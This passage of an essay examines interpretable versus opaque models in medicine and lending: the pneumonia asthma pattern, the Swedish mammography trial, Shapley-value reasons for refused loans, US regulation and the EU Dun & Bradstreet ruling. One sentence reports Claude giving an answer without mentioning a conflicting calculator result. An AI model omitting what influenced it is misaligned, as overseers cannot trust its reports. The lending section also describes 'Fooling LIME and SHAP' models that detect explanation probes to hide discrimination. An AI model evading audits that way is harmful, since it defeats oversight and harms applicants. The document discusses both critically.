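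Testing on held-out data could not reveal this fault because, as in Lipton's example of the orange basketballs, the test cases came from the same source as the training data. The held-out asthma patients had also gone to intensive care, and most of them had survived, so a model's low-risk predictions for them were accurate. Correcting the fault would probably have lowered the test score a little. In a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana imagined a model trained on a million patients that reached an AUC of 0.95 on its test set. He said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

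The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have removed it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients or without the asthma variable. They worried that there might be other patterns of the same kind. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn to associate pregnancy with lower risk, and nobody would know. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could see the weight and change it from negative to positive, or to zero. They went ahead only with models they could read, and accepted the loss of accuracy.

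Behavioural testing could have exposed the asthma pattern without anyone examining the network's internals. A tester would run each patient's record through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the scores. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused has 46 input variables, and a computer could repeat the comparison for all of them in minutes. This weakens the case for rejecting the network but doesn't eliminate it. The effect of asthma on a neural network's score can depend on the patient's age, blood pressure and other variables, so the average effect may hide a dangerous one in a small group. Changing one variable at a time also creates impossible records, such as a patient with no other diseases on record and a disease count of six.

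### A score made of curves

Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model, in which the score is a sum of one curve per input variable. For the pneumonia data it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

where p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant that sets the baseline, each x is an input variable such as age, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. The left-hand side is the log odds of death. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Letting the lines bend makes the model more accurate, and a person can still read it, because each curve fits on a small graph with the variable along the bottom and its contribution to risk up the side.

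A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. If every other curve is at zero, the age curve adds roughly 0.35 for a patient of 86, which brings the total to −1.85 and the probability to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds 1, which brings the total to −0.85 and the probability to about 30%. A doctor can follow this sum on paper, and it is the calculation the model uses to make its prediction rather than an estimate made afterwards.

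Some effects depend on two variables together. For instance, the risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but having cancer raises it most in the youngest patients. The researchers let the model add terms for pairs of variables, which appear as heat maps. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all.

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The researchers used 9,847 of the patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing. They also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained it on the records of nearly 200,000 patients, with 3,956 input variables.

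| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (simple models added one after another) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Caruana and colleagues did not train a new neural network for this comparison, but on this dataset the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02, which puts them roughly level with the additive model with pairs. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, confirms that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old networks. So by 2015 a hospital with these records could have used a readable model without losing accuracy, and looking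 inside it would have taken little more than some experts' time.

One of the graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Others showed two similar patterns that the 1990s team had not recognised, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since patients with these conditions may get more care and get it earlier. The heart rate graph had an odd shape because of how the data were recorded. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every rate they considered normal as zero.

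An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting its curve or redrawing it. The researchers centre every curve so that its average contribution is zero, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. But deletion only removes asthma's effect on the prediction, and if asthma patients are at much higher risk at home, the model will still underestimate their risk. To redraw the curve, the expert has to supply a number that the data do not contain.

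Reading the model also leaves some patterns unexplained. The estimated risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or from chance. Caruana and colleagues say that they can't yet tell, and that the curves show correlations that would change if they added or removed other variables. They noticed the asthma curve because it contradicted what doctors already knew, and they would probably have missed a false pattern that looked plausible.

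### Rudin's rule

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants interpretable models to be the norm wherever the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people wrongly assume interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that when the data consist of meaningful variables, complex and simple models often don't differ significantly in performance. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results led her team to correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm.

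She thinks post-hoc explanations are no substitute. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which. Her example of needless complexity is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, did about as well on data from Broward County in Florida. With so many factors, if clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

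Rudin suggests a possible law that would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how well readable ones perform on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since a developer that has not tried a readable model cannot know how much better the opaque one performs.

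The 2015 pneumonia results fit her argument very well, but the researchers' decision in the 1990s was stricter than her proposed law. They had no readable model that matched the network's 0.86 on the first dataset, so the law would have allowed them to use the network. They still refused because the measured accuracy described the wrong thing, and a rule that compares models by measured accuracy would not have helped them see that.

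Rudin's argument is harder to make for images, because a mammogram is a grid of pixels with no list of 46 named variables to draw curves for. She believes designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having the model compare a new case with known ones. Her law would apply to breast screening only once somebody had built such a model and shown that it performed as well.

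### A trial of 106,000 women

In Sweden's standard screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which compared this practice with reading supported by Transpara, a commercial neural network. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies most of the cancers that screening finds and about half of those that appear between screenings.

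Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. Because a radiologist read every examination, the trial measured how well radiologists and the software worked together, not how well the software worked alone.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Interval cancers matter because they tend to be aggressive. Their rate is also a good check on a screening programme's claims, since a programme can detect more cancers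 by finding harmless ones.

The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than screening without it. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. AI support narrowly passed, but the 12% difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

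Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a statistically significant difference. False alarms were no more common with AI, as 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, and that there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

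Those counts and percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers caught at screening, but only 11 fewer between screenings. Without AI, the remaining 65 or so might have been found at a later screening, or in some cases never. The evidence that AI improves detection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves health. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also found that AI improved the share of invasive cancers caught, but not the share of cancers still confined to the place where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

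Nobody needed to know how Transpara calculates its scores in order to obtain these results or act on them. Many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led the study, says it is fairly easy to start, since in principle a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems.

### The argument from aspirin

Philosophers of medicine have defended this approach against demands like Rudin's. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials proved this false. These philosophers argue that doctors know so little about causes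 that careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation, and that a hospital will harm patients if it chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand how the model works.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a hospital can demand both thorough testing and an explanation. They also question the comparison with drugs, arguing that ignorance about lithium isn't desirable just because doctors put up with it. And they point out that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because its users need to know enough about how it works to control the ways it can fail.

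The argument from aspirin is essentially right for breast screening, because the trial measured the outcome that matters, in the setting where radiologists would use the software, and compared the software with the practice it would replace.

The pneumonia network had no such evidence behind it. Its AUC measured how well it predicted deaths under the care hospitals already gave, and nobody had tested what would happen if doctors used it to decide who went home. A defender of opaque models can fairly say that the network was not wrong, because asthma patients did die less often under standard care. The mistake would have been to use its predictions for a decision nobody had tested. Somebody still has to notice that mistake. A careful reviewer might have noticed it from the list of 46 variables, none of which records the treatment a patient received. But the readable rule about asthma also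 showed which patients were in danger, which the list could not have done.

A clinical trial of the network would have tested the right decision, but doctors would have sent some asthma patients home, and the researchers would have learned of the fault from the deaths. They might have missed it if the network made better choices for everyone else and the overall death rate fell. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations before a trial to discard models that make no clinical sense. The pneumonia researchers did much the same when they read the project's rules before putting any model in charge of admissions.

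### Explanations for a single patient

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, doubts that explanations help doctors judge individual predictions. As Cinà and colleagues report, she and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for understanding a model in general. But they argue that a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of a particular case is sensible, and falls back on intuition.

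Cinà and colleagues think this applies mostly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor does not know whether the network responded to the kidney's shape or to something else in the same place. In Rudin's example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. In a health record, by contrast, a glucose level means something by itself. The model of hospital returns predicted a 93% probability that one patient would return, and the largest contributions came from the patient's 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. A doctor can check those facts and decide whether they justify the prediction.

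The marks that Transpara puts on a mammogram don't tell the radiologist why an area looks suspicious, but the radiologist can examine the area and form an independent opinion. The trial cannot show whether the marks helped, because screening in the AI group differed in both the marks and the way the reading work was divided. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that even explanations which do not reproduce a model's reasoning can make doctors and software more accurate as a team. A trial could test that directly by showing the marks to only half of the radiologists.

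Explanations can also make doctors too trusting. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. This is awkward for Rudin's view, because the model was readable. Ghassemi concludes that explanations should be used in audits, where people look for flaws and biases. Experts made the asthma discovery in this way, by reading the whole model before anyone used it, when they had time to be suspicious and no patient waiting.

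### The next hospital

A trial's result applies to the place and the version of the system that the researchers tested. In *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert lists the limits of the Swedish trial: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity or evaluate cost-effectiveness.

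Unlike aspirin, software also changes. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, and the two were about equal for interval cancers. Even an update that looks like an improvement changes which images get a second radiologist, because the Swedish arrangement uses the top score to decide this. The trial did not test the new division of images between single and double reading.

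Google's mammography system had this problem in Britain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a study of 115,973 old mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, in which the system caught 54.1% of cancers over 39 months of follow-up and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. Running it there showed that the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a case.

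Looking inside a model can sometimes give an earlier warning. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine. Because the word was related to the equipment rather than the lungs, the network's accuracy could drop at a hospital with different machines. Rudin thinks that a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed this. She is probably right about the explanation, since a heat map that highlights a printed word is easy to interpret. The example therefore lends some support to post-hoc methods, which she wants people to stop relying on.

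A hospital that adopts a screening model will need a long time to check the model's accuracy for itself. At the rates in the Swedish trial, 10,000 screened women would have about 80 cancers, counting those that appear in the following two years. With 80 cases, the margin of error on a detection rate of 80% is nearly nine percentage points either way, too wide to tell the AI group's result from the control group's. The hospital can notice a possible problem much sooner by tracking the share of examinations that get the top score each week. If that share is well above or below what the developer reported, or jumps after a software update or a change of machine, the staff can go back to two readers for every woman while they find out why.

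## Refused loans in the United States

An American lender cannot rely on a model's accuracy alone, because every applicant it refuses is entitled to a statement of reasons. This right comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it. Customers are also entitled to reasons when a lender closes their account, makes its terms worse or refuses their request for a higher credit limit.

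*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, summarizes the main requirements. A lender must give an applicant the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the bank was following its internal policy, is not enough. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if she cannot see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender may not name a factor that its system did not score, or tick the nearest entry on a standard form when the true reason is missing. It also cannot just list the key factors behind a credit bureau's score. But the official commentary on Regulation B adds that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". European law requires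 more.

Congress began requiring lenders to explain refusals in 1976, expecting that this would discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes in their records. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment. If the lender cites the missed payment, the applicant can have the record corrected. If it mistakenly cites high debt, she may spend a year paying off a loan that had nothing to do with the refusal.

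To refuse someone a loan lawfully, a lender therefore has to know which inputs counted most against that person, but not how the model combined them.

### The withdrawn circulars

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not make credit decisions with models so complex that the lender cannot accurately identify its reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The bureau wrote in an endnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, and with less readable models it may not be able to. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), the bureau concluded that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if its entries don't accurately reflect the principal reasons for a refusal.

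The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it has not reinstated either circular.

The withdrawal did not change the act or the regulation, and the argument of the 2022 circular depends only on them. If a lender must give accurate reasons, it cannot lawfully use a model that makes this impossible. Specialists still read the law this way. FinRegLab, a research group that studies technology in lending, treats specific and accurate reasons as a legal requirement for machine learning models in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, wrote in August comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that federal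 law already obliges lenders to explain adverse decisions and that Congress should hold them to it (NCLC, 2026).

A lender with an opaque model may still feel safer than it did in 2024, because the bureau no longer warns that it won't accept a model's complexity as an excuse. But applicants can sue under the act themselves.

### Dividing the blame for a low score

A lender that uses a traditional scorecard can easily find the reasons for a refusal, because it adds up points for each input variable and can see where the applicant lost the most. The additive model from the pneumonia study would work equally well. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no separate points to compare, so lenders that use one usually turn to a post-hoc explanation. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its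 members.

Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a score of 700. An applicant with high debt who is otherwise typical scores 660, and one with a short credit history who is otherwise typical scores 680. The actual applicant has both problems and scores 600. The lender's cutoff is 670, so it refuses her and has to divide the 100-point gap between her score and the typical one between debt and credit history.

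The difficulty is that the cost of each problem depends on whether the other is already present. Starting from a typical applicant, high debt takes the score from 700 to 660, a loss of 40 points. Starting from someone with a short history, it takes the score from 680 to 600, a loss of 80. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

debt: ½ × [(660 − 700) + (600 − 680)] = ½ × (−40 − 80) = −60

history: ½ × [(680 − 700) + (600 − 660)] = ½ × (−20 − 60) = −40

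Together they add up to −100 points, the whole gap between this applicant and a typical one. Much of the method's appeal is that it counts every point exactly once. The lender would give high debt as the first reason and short credit history as the second.

With more inputs, the principle is the same. The Shapley value of input i is the average, over every order in which one could add the inputs, of

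v(S and i) − v(S)

where S is the set of inputs added before i, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs have the applicant's own values. Thirty inputs can form more than a billion such sets, so software either samples them or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

The basic calculation uses only scores, so anyone who can send the model altered applications and read the results can do it and still know very little about how the model works. A second model might always take off 60 points for high debt and 40 for a short history. It would also give this applicant 600, with Shapley values of −60 and −40, so she would get the same list of reasons in her notice. But if she paid off her debts and applied again, the first model would give her 680 and she would get the loan, while the second would give her 660 and the lender would refuse her again. The results differ because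 debt and a short history make each other worse only in the first model.

Both notices would be lawful, because the lender does not have to describe how a factor affected the decision. But the applicant would probably read either one as advice to pay off her debts, and in one case paying them off would not help. A lender that wanted to be more helpful could rerun her application with the debt removed and tell her the result, still without looking inside the model.

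### When explanations conflict

The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary on Regulation B allows a comparison with all applicants or with those who barely passed. For example, a scorecard might deduct 2 points for each percentage point of income that goes to debt payments and add 5 points for each year of credit history. The applicant spends 45% of her income on debt payments and has a four-year credit history. The averages below are invented.

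| Compared with | Average share of income spent on debt | Average credit history | Points lost to debt | Points lost to history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40% | 10 years | 10 | 30 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 30% | 6 years | 30 | 10 |

She is 40 points behind under either comparison, but the main reason changes from a short history to high debt. This change does not come from an opaque model, since the whole scorecard fits in a sentence. With two inputs, the lender can name both. But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so in a model with forty inputs the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the lender gives her.

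Inputs that tend to go together cause a worse problem. To find the score for "high debt alone", the software has to fill in the other inputs. It can take them from typical applicants, but this may create people who could not exist, like the pneumonia patient with no other diseases and a disease count of six. It can instead use the values that usually accompany high debt, which are more realistic but can lead it to attribute a refusal to an input that the model ignores.

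For example, suppose a model receives debt and income but uses only debt. It gives a score of 700 to a typical applicant and 660 to one with high debt. People with low incomes tend to have more debt, so their average score is 680, and the software takes this as the score for low income alone. For an applicant with high debt and low income, the Shapley calculation then assigns −30 to debt and −10 to income. If the lender puts low income on the notice, it breaks the rule against naming factors that its system did not score.

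*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six post-hoc explanation methods on several datasets, including one of German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and in what order. Data scientists surveyed for the paper often settled such disagreements by rules of thumb. A lender in the same position might be tempted to choose the reasons that are easiest to defend.

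Even if all the methods agreed, they could be wrong about the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex and hid this from two popular methods, one of them based on Shapley values. Both methods work by feeding a model altered records, many of which look unlike any real person. The models detected these records and judged them by some harmless factor while still discriminating against real people, so the explanations pointed to the harmless factor. An honest lender would never build such a model, but its explanation software relies on the same kind of altered records, and an ordinary model may also behave differently on these than on real applications.

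FinRegLab advises lenders to check that an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it. One way is to take a batch of refused applications, substitute typical values for the factors the lender was going to name, and score the applications again. If those factors were the principal reasons, the scores should improve more than when the lender replaces other factors. In the example above, replacing income would change nothing, and the lender would discover its mistake. This is a behavioural test of the explanation, and a lender can run it on a model it bought as long as the vendor lets it submit altered applications.

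### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks also answer to supervisors, who want to know whether the banks can rely on their own models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that remained the main reference for 15 years. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

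The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as financial losses, errors in a bank's accounts and poor management decisions. They recommend that banks test a model before using it, compare its predictions with what later happens, and have it reviewed by independent experts with enough standing to get it changed. They mention interpretability once, when discussing how a bank validating a model should assess whether its design is sound. For some models, this may mean evaluating the underlying theory. For others, the agencies write, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical, so a bank could choose the comparison without examining how its model works.

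Comparing predictions with outcomes has a particular weakness in lending, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have. If a model wrongly turns away a group of reliable applicants, its record on approved loans can still look excellent. Similarly, doctors could not tell from asthma patients' good outcomes under intensive care how those patients would do at home. A loan officer who reads the reasons for a few hundred refusals might notice something odd, just as the doctors noticed the rule about asthma.

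Many banks buy their models, and SR 26-2 covers these too. The agencies recognise that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but they still consider it good practice for the bank to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and to have it validated in-house or externally. They do not explain how a bank can judge the design of a model whose method the vendor won't disclose. In practice, the bank would have to rely on the vendor's documents and its own tests.

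The agencies say the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

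Banks may feel less free than this suggests. The 2011 document was also called guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was in effect a rule. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, makes this point and predicts that examiners will keep asking questions.

SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, such as language models, or to agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the agencies regard both as new and changing quickly. Suppose a bank has a language model read applicants' bank statements and recommend whom to refuse. SR 26-2 would offer the bank only a reminder to apply its own risk controls, but the bank would still have to give each refused applicant accurate reasons. It could ask the model to write them, but a language model's reply can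 leave out something that influenced it, as when Claude gave its own answer to a sum without mentioning that the calculator had given a different one. The bank would have to test the model's reasons like any other explanation, by changing the bank statements and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The agency now uses that term for AI in general, following an executive order.) The framework covers credit decisions and lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when classifying a system's risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC notes that AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties, though the opacity of AI may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework isn't binding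 either, but banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework does too little for borrowers. It objects that the framework lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The first demand largely repeats existing law. The audits would change more, because auditors could check the reasons given to an applicant against the model, which the applicant has no way to do.

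### Discrimination and stand-in variables

An accurate list of reasons can also hide discrimination. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Suppose a model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and most of those it refuses for this are women who took time off to raise children. The lender can truthfully give the gap as the reason in every case. Neither a single notice nor a perfect set of Shapley values for one applicant would reveal the pattern. To find it, the lender has to compare refusal rates for men and women, then test how well the model predicts without employment gaps as a variable.

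Barr had said earlier that a lack of explainability makes such risks worse, ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. He described explainability as the degree to which a bank can understand how data and variables inform its credit decisions. His warnings don't create a new duty, but an existing one applies to rental data. If a report from an outside company contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify that company, so it needs to know which of the records it bought affected the score.

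Federal pressure on lenders to look for stand-in variables is weakening. Regulation B has long included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that excluded far more women than men, even unintentionally. The lender was not liable if the practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the test but leave the duty to give reasons unchanged. The bureau narrowed the regulation in 2026, and opponents have sued to overturn the change. A lender that stops looking for such patterns could be liable if the lawsuit succeeds, and may still be liable under state law even if it fails.

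Colorado, by contrast, will entitle lenders to the developer's account of the data behind a credit model once its amended law takes effect in January 2027. The law will not show lenders how the model works inside, but a lender that learns a vendor used rental records would know to test for the problem Barr describes. It could also ask whether the vendor's data included people like its own applicants.

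### What the law rewards

American law generally rewards a lender for having a list of reasons it can defend. The list must be accurate, which is demanding with a complex model, but a lender can meet that requirement by testing how scores respond to changes in the inputs. Careful tests of the reasons, and of refusal rates across groups, would secure most of c, the avoided legal penalties in the calculation of what inspection is worth. The lender could not expect to gain much more by working out how its model combines debt with credit history, because no federal rule requires it to disclose this.

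The duty does give lenders a reason to prefer models that people can read. With a scorecard or an additive model, the lender takes its reasons from the same sum that produced the score, so it has no approximation to validate. In an invented example, a more complex model would save a lender $300,000 a year in bad loans, but validating its explanations would cost $400,000, so the lender should keep the scorecard. If the complex model would save $5 million instead, the lender would probably adopt it and pay for the validation. The law allows this as long as the reasons are accurate.

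## A refused phone contract in Austria and the European duty to explain

In the European Union, a company that turns someone down automatically must explain how it used that person's data, which is more than American law requires of a lender. The leading case began with a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend the contract with a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the specialist company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). National courts across the EU must follow the judgment when they face a similar question, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

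The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company went to a federal court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from revealing more than it already had. It had sent CK a score and told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

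The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert's answer included the data about CK, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let CK check all this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had particular reason to want a check because the score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her the contract based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

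### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which data the company used and how, and the company cannot refuse to give it because the calculation is complex. The Court derived this from the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows people to contest a purely automated decision and to give their view of it, and they can hardly do either without knowing the reasons for the decision.

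An explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail does not satisfy the duty. If the score came from a small neural network with a million weights, a complete account of one refusal would contain about a million multiplications. CK could read them all without learning whether her age or address had counted against her.

The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might instead accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If x is the applicant's data and d(x) is the decision, the software looks for

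the x′ closest to x for which d(x′) ≠ d(x)

and reports the difference between them. CK might learn, to invent an example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. This can be more informative than the American list of reasons, which left the applicant in the earlier example unable to tell whether paying off her debts would win her the loan.

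A company can produce such statements by running altered applications through the model, so it doesn't need to know how the model works inside. When the Court describes the right as covering "the functioning of the mechanism involved", it means how a company turns a person's data into a decision, explained so that the person can follow it. The Court also quotes official guidelines that don't require a company to disclose the full algorithm.

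The word "actually" sets the stricter requirement in the ruling. Dun & Bradstreet had described a calculation with equal weights, whose result contradicted the refusal. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment was different, the company would have to explain how it had reached that assessment. Explaining another calculation would not be enough, and neither would explaining a simplified stand-in model that behaves differently from the original in the customer's case.

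Companies can't avoid the duty by claiming trade secrecy either. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A judge could therefore inspect the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted and show CK only part of it.

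The mobile operator had not built the scoring system, and the duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet. In 2023 the Court had ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a score can count as an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). A scoring company therefore can't avoid the duty by saying that its client made the decision. The client still has to deal with the customer and would be wise to get a contractual right to submit altered applications for scoring.

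### The AI Act's duties and dates

The GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. The EU AI Act also covers many decisions in which a person has the final say, if the system is "high-risk". High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

Article 13 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any features it has for explaining its output. Article 14 requires them to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions,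 assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by such a decision the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in it and the decision's main elements.

None of these articles requires anyone to understand a model's mechanism. Article 14 comes closest, because it refers to tools for interpreting output, but a deployer could satisfy it with a well-tested post-hoc explanation and staff who know when the system tends to fail. Górski reads Articles 13 and 14 similarly, as rules that give deployers the tools and knowledge to interpret a system's output. Górski also mentions that authorities can obtain a system's source code. A neural network's code would show them how the arithmetic works but not why the network turned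 somebody down.

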